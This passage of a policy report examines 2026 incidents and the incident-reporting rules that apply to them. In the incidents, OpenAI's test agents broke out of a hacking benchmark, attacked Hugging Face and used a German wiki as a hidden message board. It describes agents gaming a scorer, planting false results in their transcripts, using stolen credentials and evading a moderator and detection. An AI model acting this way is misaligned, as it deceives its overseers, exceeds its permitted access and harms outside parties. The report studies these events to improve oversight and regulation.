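About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already well established on the board took part.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, the named weakness cannot be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

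Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They spent the next days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

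The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

This differs from OpenAI's first account, in which the agents wanted the solutions. To test this, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When asked for each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent.

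Those figures are less reliable than they look, because written reasoning can mislead, the two motives overlap heavily, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. The order of events is better evidence, because agents already had a way to produce the flags two days before they broke into Hugging Face and so had little need to steal them.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but only a few held back. One continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another agent declined to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering, although this agent had found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

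The investigators also found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained false results that agents had planted in the record of their own commands. All of these false results were small, obvious tests of a way to deceive the scorer. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion because better forgeries would be harder to find.

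Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. This gave them a further reason for caution, because about 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on Sol, and its analysis, which was well over a thousand pages long, contained mistakes. Sol left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In another case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description.

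The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but could not rule it out, so the numbers of messages and agents are more reliable than the conclusions about what the agents intended. It would have been sensible to have another company's model repeat the key searches, but the report does not say whether OpenAI would have allowed it.

### What each company could see

Hugging Face could see the damage and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its later timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a summary on a link blog. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do, Fortune (2026) reports. His conclusion fits the agents' written reasoning, but he had to infer it from their actions.

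The safeguards on commercial AI models can also obstruct investigations of incidents like this one. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with such models, the safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. Wijk and colleagues had the same trouble with Sol until OpenAI gave them a version without those safeguards. An outside investigator would need another solution if the company was unwilling to help.

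Only OpenAI could connect the attack to the model's training. Its technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the test, copied the original into its answer and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI searched the records of a training run for the main model and found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on, and that agents increasingly shared data through channels they were not supposed to have. These are the most useful findings for preventing a repeat, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked them because the investigators had agreed not to study training.

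The accounts agree on the central facts. In the agents' stored files, OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response, which is how the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack. The accounts differ on smaller details. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. Neither report explains the difference, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

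OpenAI's explanations of the motive are not entirely consistent either. Its technical report still says that the agents looked for solutions online. The blog post says this too, but adds that many agents already had the right flag and kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that did not exist. This is much closer to the outsiders' conclusion. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that the technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. The blog post quotes some, but OpenAI chose the extracts.

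### Who controlled the terms

LessWrong readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators but criticised the terms of the investigation. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could cut text from it, end the arrangement or refuse to invite the same people next time. Another thought the team was far too small and asked why it could not examine the week in which agents took over part of OpenAI's own systems.

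Wijk and colleagues partly agree. They write that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The admission is unusually frank, and the pressure it describes would exist even if OpenAI had behaved perfectly, because investigators who need an invitation have to think about future ones.

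Without the outside investigation, there would have been only OpenAI's report. Simon Willison, a software developer, noted that OpenAI's report mostly repeated a talk it had given earlier in August, while the outside report had many new details, especially the number of agents involved. The outside investigators also corrected the account of the motive, measured the tampering with transcripts and showed that the first records they received were incomplete. OpenAI could have refused to supply more, and the investigators would then have published that limitation.

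The investigators' findings about the agents therefore deserve a good deal of trust. The report does not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or its staff acted reasonably, because the investigators had agreed not to ask. OpenAI mentions the outside review several times in its publications, and readers could easily mistake it for a more general endorsement.

### Questions for an investigator with legal powers

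In July, before either report appeared, the Institute for Law & AI published *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary that set out what the public still needed to know. Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that state law required OpenAI to report the incident. They argued that authorities often learn what to ask only after a serious event, and then need investigative powers to get the answers. The table gives some of the commentary's questions and the answers that were public by the end of August.

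| Question | Answer | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| How hard was the test environment to escape? | Agents had to combine several previously unknown flaws | OpenAI |
| What instructions and incentives did the agents have? | To use only the named weakness, or fail the task | Wijk and colleagues |
| How did the models differ from public ones? | Filters against hacking were off; OpenAI withheld some details of the main model's training | Both |
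| Had OpenAI seen similar behaviour before? | Yes, since May | OpenAI |
| How long did OpenAI take to notice? | 11 days from the new message board to the alert | OpenAI |
| How soon did it tell Hugging Face? | The day it found evidence of a connection | OpenAI |
| When would testing restart, and with what safeguards? | Some work was slowly resuming under new controls | OpenAI |

OpenAI answered most of these without being legally required to. But almost everything known about its conduct depends on statements from OpenAI and advisers it hired, such as the security company CrowdStrike.

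An investigator with legal powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board could go further. They could demand the messages in which the internal team described what it saw in late May, and find out who read them. They could ask the staff who let the test continue on 27 June what they knew and whether anyone had worried about delaying the research. They could also get the records from 13 to 19 July, which the three outsiders never saw.

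They might also ask to run experiments on the main model. OpenAI shut it down after the incident and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so Wijk and colleagues could not question it. With access, they could have given it the same impossible tasks without a message board, or with a clear way to report a broken task, and seen whether it still attacked anything. That would have tested the explanation that OpenAI and the outside investigators both give, which is so far based on reading what the agents wrote.

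### Changes at OpenAI and incidents elsewhere

In August, OpenAI said it would monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they used tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests. It would also isolate risky tests more strictly and give models rewards in training for stopping when a task is impossible. For the most severe alerts, staff would have to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

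The 30-minute rule directly addresses the mistake of 27 June, provided that somebody classes such an alert as severe. The alarm that day was real and the responders knew roughly what had caused it, so the new rule would have barred them from letting the test continue. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but OpenAI ran that comparison after studying the incident and improving its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour.

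Other companies' agents have behaved similarly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Anthropic later disclosed the false police tip and visa applications that its test models had sent to real authorities. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. None of these cases has had a public investigation as detailed as the one at OpenAI.

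### One case in detail or many in brief

An incident database entry written in late July would have recorded that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. That would have been an accurate summary of the public sources, but it would have suggested the wrong remedy, because hiding the answers would have done little to stop agents that could already generate them. The detailed study points to three problems that developers can look for in their own tests: impossible tasks, the lack of any accepted way to give up, and a server that let supposedly separate agents communicate.

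The investigation also supplies facts that the Agent Incident Registry lacks, such as the access each agent had. It shows what the agents could reach each day, what they tried and which attempts failed.

But this single case is hard to generalise from, even though it involved 1,200 agents, because nearly all of them were copies of one model, taking the same test and reading the same messages. More than 90 percent of an established group joined the attack, but they were copying one another to some extent, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a lone agent would do the same. The transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare them with the thousands that didn't.

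A database is better suited to finding out whether the problem recurs. If several companies reported that agents had built message boards during tests, the cause would probably be shared training methods rather than one company's server. If such reports stopped after companies removed impossible tasks, that would be some evidence that the change worked. Each report could be short, as long as it recorded the same few facts.

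According to The Decoder, METR has called on companies to log every incident of this kind and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, preferably by outsiders. OpenAI invited investigators in after Hugging Face had made the attack public. An outside body that could read the whole log could choose which cases to investigate, including ones that no victim had noticed.

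## California's incident reporting law

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in voluntarily. California, where the company is based, already had an incident reporting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It took effect in January 2026 and was the first of its kind in any American state, but state officials concluded that it did not cover the break-in.

SB 53 builds on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at Governor Gavin Newsom's request. The report called its approach "trust but verify". Under SB 53, companies choose and publish their own safety practices, and they send state officials information that can be used to check those practices.

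### Who reports, and what they send

SB 53 applies to companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, count as "large" frontier developers and have extra duties, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' summary, *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). A threshold based on computing is easy to apply, but it will miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. When Governor Newsom signed the law, he announced that the state's technology department would recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025).

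A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The text of the statute, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, requires very little in the report to the emergency office:

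- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with the company's internal use of a model

A company could leave out the model's name, the number of agents involved and how the problem was discovered. It could also omit the date it discovered the incident, and without that date the state can't tell whether the report met the 15-day deadline. If the company learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

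Members of the public can file reports through the same online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could be valuable because companies often use their strongest models internally before anyone else can, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. But Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, companies have a reason to assess the risk less carefully or not at all.

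SB 53 exempts these documents from California's public records law, so journalists and researchers can't use that law to obtain them. The state may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. That provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, which only officials with a specific need may see. Arnold and Llerena criticise state limits on sharing this kind of information, because it is probably the information most relevant to national security.

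SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a serious danger to the public. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that employees can sue over violations of these rights and recover their legal fees. These protections could lead employees to report incidents that a company has kept quiet. But they apply only if the employee reasonably believes that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. An engineer who saw the OpenAI agents' notes to one another in May might not have been sure of either.

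The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. However, before the law took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

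### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Much of the definition depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the exceptions, including lawful federal activity and information already public in a similar form.

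| Critical safety incident | Did the Hugging Face break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results | No, nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | No, the damage was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, nobody was hurt |
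| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk; tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count | Unclear |

The requirement for physical injury excludes many incidents. If thieves copied a company's most dangerous model, or an agent took over thousands of computers, neither event would fall into the first or third category unless somebody was hurt. When someone has died or a billion dollars of property has been lost, the government will usually know about it without a report from the company.

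New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, so they have the same gaps. New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena object that internal-use reports could become inaccessible inside a state agency, and they single out Illinois.

### Applying the fourth category to Hugging Face

Only the fourth category could have covered the break-in. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three elements and conclude that each is uncertain.

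The first requirement is that the agents used deception against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The outside investigators later found that agents had planted false results to fool an automatic scorer, but OpenAI was not using one. The agents had also escaped onto the internet by exploiting flaws in a server, which subverted OpenAI's controls but did not necessarily deceive anyone.

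OpenAI could therefore argue that the agents did not use deception to defeat any of the real controls, which they got past by other means. The state could reply that planting false evidence is an attempt to subvert monitoring even if the agents misunderstood how the monitoring worked. Another agent sent malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but this would not count, because the law covers only deception against the developer.

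The exclusion for tests is easier to deal with. Arnold and Llerena think the event arguably fell outside it, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking within set tasks, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. The exclusion is narrower than the news site Mission Local suggests when it describes SB 53 as covering incidents that happen "outside of an evaluation". If every test were exempt, a company would never have to report an agent that deceived it during one, even if the deception was unexpected.

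Finally, the incident would have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. Hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the legal definition of catastrophic risk explicitly includes such behaviour. But the agents caused limited financial damage and no injuries, and concluding that they could cause 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage requires several further assumptions. Arnold and Llerena add that most improvements in AI increase the possible consequences of an agent's actions, so greater hacking ability can hardly be enough by itself.

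On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His reading of the law is reasonable, but OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation, which contain much of the evidence on deception, did not come out until 16 days later.

### Needing the facts before the report

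Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize the law for being circular. A company has to report only if a model deceived it and the event showed a greater catastrophic risk. Establishing either usually takes an investigation, which is what a report is meant to start.

These conditions are demanding. In the Hugging Face case, the outside investigators could not be certain what the agents had intended, even with the agents' transcripts. SB 53 leaves the company to judge whether the conditions are met. The 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so a company that is still deciding whether an event qualifies can argue that the 15 days have not started. A company that investigates less carefully is also less likely to find something that it must report.

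The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity problem at an AI company. That is a good reason to leave out the theft of a company's payroll records, but a weaker reason to leave out the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI company's own models carried out the attack.

Arnold and Llerena would make loss of control or deception enough to trigger a report, without proof of both deception and catastrophic risk. They would also have companies report security failures, unexpected behaviour, and signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking. A company could send a simple notice first and the details once it had contained the problem. Companies could include less urgent events in periodic reports and sometimes combine and anonymise them.

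The timing of the Hugging Face case supports a wider reporting duty. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the agents' notes and their internet access around 26 May. If the law had required a notice within 15 days of discovering such a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to notify the state by about 10 June, a month before the attack. This assumes the team would have recognised the importance of what it saw, which is doubtful, because on-call staff let the test continue after a more serious alert on 27 June. Still, a short list of reportable events would have given staff definite criteria to check.

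One objection is that a wider definition would produce many trivial reports and distract engineers during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena answer that California's reports are short enough that the state can reasonably ask for more of them, and that only the narrow group of severe incidents needs a long one. They also want officials to be able to adjust the categories as they learn which reports are useful. SB 53's section on incident reporting currently lets the emergency office write regulations about which federal rules are equivalent to California's, but not about what companies must report. If the office recognised a federal rule as equivalent, companies could follow it instead, even if it did not require them to send reports to California.

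### California moves to change the law

After the break-in, OpenAI's leaders publicly called for a stronger SB 53. In 2024 they had opposed its predecessor, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. It probably would have come closer than SB 53, because a model acting on its own could have triggered a report without deceiving anyone. But the incident would also have had to demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, so OpenAI could still have argued that it didn't have to report it.

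Newsom responded on 18 September. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency two months to recommend changes to the law, including extending the definition of critical safety incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that companies had recently disclosed. The order also asked about a "kill switch", independent checks of companies' safety documents, and auditors inside AI laboratories.

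An audit could uncover an incident that a company had failed to notice or report. Newsom had signed two bills on auditing earlier that month, but neither requires AI developers to hire an auditor. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state approves auditing organisations. If someone later sues an audited developer over harm, a court may consider the audit but need not treat it as decisive. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence.

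The recommendations appeared on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, and independent testing during training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the recommendations, the state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

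None of this changes companies' duties until the Legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Moses notes that California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, and an urgent bill needs a two-thirds vote. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore leave the current definition in place until 2028.

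### What the Attorney General obtained

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could act without a new law. His office was already investigating the break-in when it served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It asks the court to order changes at the company, take any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law.

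OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports on the incident. Those reports count in its favour, but the outside investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, whose adequacy is central to the lawsuit.

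Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of losing control of agents in tests, but had made only 27 of them public. If this is correct, about two-thirds of the known incidents were not public, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of an incident.

A private lawsuit shows how much the definition matters. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and other advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint cites reports that several companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of attacks and similar events. Without a common definition, nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from more failures, better searching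 or a lower threshold for what counts as an incident.

Litigation could also resolve disagreements about the facts. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's August report, the company's own security alert came first, and OpenAI then informed Hugging Face. Internal messages and sworn testimony could show which account is right. But a lawsuit may take years, and if the parties settle, much of the evidence may never become public.

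### What outsiders could learn from a yearly summary

California has not published the number of incident reports it has received. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The entry for this report in the state's register of official reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline and lists nothing as filed.

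If the first summary shows no incidents, this could mean that none happened, that companies did not notice them, that none met the definition or that someone broke the law by not reporting them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A summary with no incidents would not show whether companies are complying. It could also omit incidents reported only by members of the public, because the office does not have to review those reports.

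If the summary covers only one or two incidents, the developers involved would be hard to keep anonymous. NASA can publish a pilot's account of a mistake without identifying the pilot because thousands of others could have made it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a sentence about agents escaping a hacking test and attacking a platform for sharing models would identify OpenAI. The emergency office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The summary may therefore contain little more than a count of incidents, perhaps divided between internal use and public products.

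Such a count would have some value for legislators. If most incidents came from internal use, they would have evidence that rules about publicly released models were missing much of the danger. But researchers would not learn which safeguards had failed or whether several companies had the same problem. They also could not calculate a failure rate, because developers don't have to report how many agents they ran.

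This is disappointing for a law intended to produce evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that governments that act too early on AI may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by giving governments better information. They call the law a critical first step, but say California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents and decide how to prioritize the reports. They know the law well and are well connected. One contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

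Triage would be more useful to researchers if the office recorded the same facts about every incident. It could ask companies when the behaviour began, when and how they discovered it, and which safeguard failed. Companies would not have to answer, and the office could publish the totals without naming anyone. If the totals showed that outsiders had discovered most of the incidents, for example, every developer would have reason to improve its monitoring.

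Totals like these hide a company's identity only if they combine enough incidents, and the current definition may cover almost none. If the Legislature extended it to loss of control, and if OpenAI alone really has had more than 80 such cases, the state could publish much more detailed figures without revealing which company each incident came from.

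## Serious incident reports under the EU AI Act

California's form collects four facts about an incident from developers. The European Union also asks for the model involved, the chain of events and, later, the root cause. But companies must report only incidents that meet a legal definition of "serious", and several 2026 failures at AI laboratories fit that definition poorly.

The EU AI Act requires two groups to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. They report to the national authority of the country where the incident happened. Article 55 covers developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They report to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the Act, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25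 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

One failure could trigger both duties. If a recruitment tool built on an OpenAI model systematically rejected women, the tool's supplier would report to the national authority, and OpenAI might have to report to the AI Office.

### What counts as serious, and how soon to report it

Both duties depend on Article 3(49), which Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* summarises. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

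- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition is much broader than California's in one respect, because harm to a single person can be enough, without proof of a catastrophic risk. But it covers only harms that have already happened, so a near miss does not count.

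Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. Specific deadlines are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that the Commission accepts as a way to comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code.

| Result of the incident | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
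| Breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

These are maximums. They run from when the company becomes aware of the incident or, under the Code, of its model's part in it.

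Article 55 has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the article until 2 August 2026.

Suppliers of high-risk systems have longer to prepare because the EU has amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postpones most high-risk obligations to 2027 and 2028, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Commission had proposed December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment software, and August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. Suppliers will probably file few reports under Article 73 before their obligations apply. The Commission published draft guidance on the article and a separate reporting template in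 2025, but the guidance does not cover general-purpose models, according to a summary on the legal website Mondaq.

### From a first notice to a root cause

On 4 November 2025, the Commission issued a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models. The template's fields follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, describes the stages of reporting.

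The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any recommendations it has for the authorities. If the company doesn't yet know some of this, it says so in the report and sends the rest. It then updates the report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final version within 60 days after that.

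The final version adds two things that researchers would find especially useful. One is a root-cause analysis, including the inputs the model received, the outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. The other is any related pattern the company has noticed. This can include data on near misses, which the AI Office can therefore receive after a serious incident.

This design avoids part of the problem that Arnold and Llerena found in California's law, where a company may need to investigate an event before it knows whether to report it. A European developer still has to decide whether an incident is serious, but it can explain the cause later. Filing a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

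The 60-day deadline for a complete analysis begins only when the incident is resolved, and a company may take a long time to decide that it has fixed a model's tendency to misbehave. Until then, it only has to send the AI Office updates.

### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

On 11 May 2026 AI agents began posting "test link" edits on a practice page for wiki software. By 24 May agents were leaving lists of links on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. A human moderator cleaned up the apparent spam on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week, according to Willison.

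The OpenAI agents were using the wiki as a message board. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter, describes messages about how to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and avoid detection. When the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages alphabetically, they made backups with names beginning "ZZZ". The activity lasted about two months and produced about 18,000 messages, according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026).

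Two outsiders uncovered it in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity: Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher. About half the agents had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", though this is weak evidence because anyone can pick a name. But server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards.

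Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI officials had known of the incident for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and classified it as misalignment, meaning the models had acted in ways OpenAI did not intend. It also promised a framework for disclosing such events, which it published later that month.

On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said OpenAI had filed an incident report. He would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He added that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

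There is even some doubt that this report exists. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki incident. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report. In the Belgian news agency Belga's account, which appears in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), he mentions "an incident report" without specifying its subject. The Commission could clear up this kind of confusion by publishing a list of the reports it receives, with dates.

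The table shows how much of the Commission's template an outsider could have filled in when the story broke.

| Item in the template | Public evidence in early September |
|---|---|
| Dates | May to July 2026 |
| Harm and victims | Work for the moderator and damage to a little-used site; no measured loss |
| Chain of events | Visible in the wiki's edits, but not inside OpenAI |
| Model | Unknown |
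| Evidence of involvement | Agents' names, server logs and visits by OpenAI staff |
| Company's response | A promised disclosure framework |
| Recommendation to authorities | Unknown |
| Root cause | Unknown, though the agents seemed to be working on test or training tasks |
| Related patterns | The Hugging Face attack, in which agents also built message boards |

### Which deadline applies when nobody is hurt

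OpenAI's label describes how the agents behaved, while the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown that they seriously harmed people or property. The Next Web therefore argues that the incident had no obvious reporting deadline.

The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches fits this case most closely, because the outside researchers found that the agents had tried to tamper with the wiki itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that this was attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed. Even if Olejnik is right, an attempt against a dormant wiki may not be a "serious" breach.

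Regnier's refusal to give the date matters because OpenAI's report could have been on time under one deadline and late under the other. Suppose OpenAI's officials learned of the incident on 21 August, two weeks before the Reuters story. A report sent on 4 September would have been nine days late under a five-day deadline but a day early under a 15-day deadline.

A company could also challenge the five-day category, because cybersecurity breaches do not appear in the Act's definition. The Commission has said that these breaches count as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that its guidance isn't binding. They consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face attack. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it did, but warn that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty.

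Another case suggests that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. In May its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry, and outside researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said that the agents had performed harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says the Act required one, but that depends on how serious an incident has to be to require a report, which Euractiv says the law leaves unclear.

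Making any loss of control reportable, as Arnold and Llerena propose for California, would remove much of this uncertainty.

### Research models and the demand for evidence

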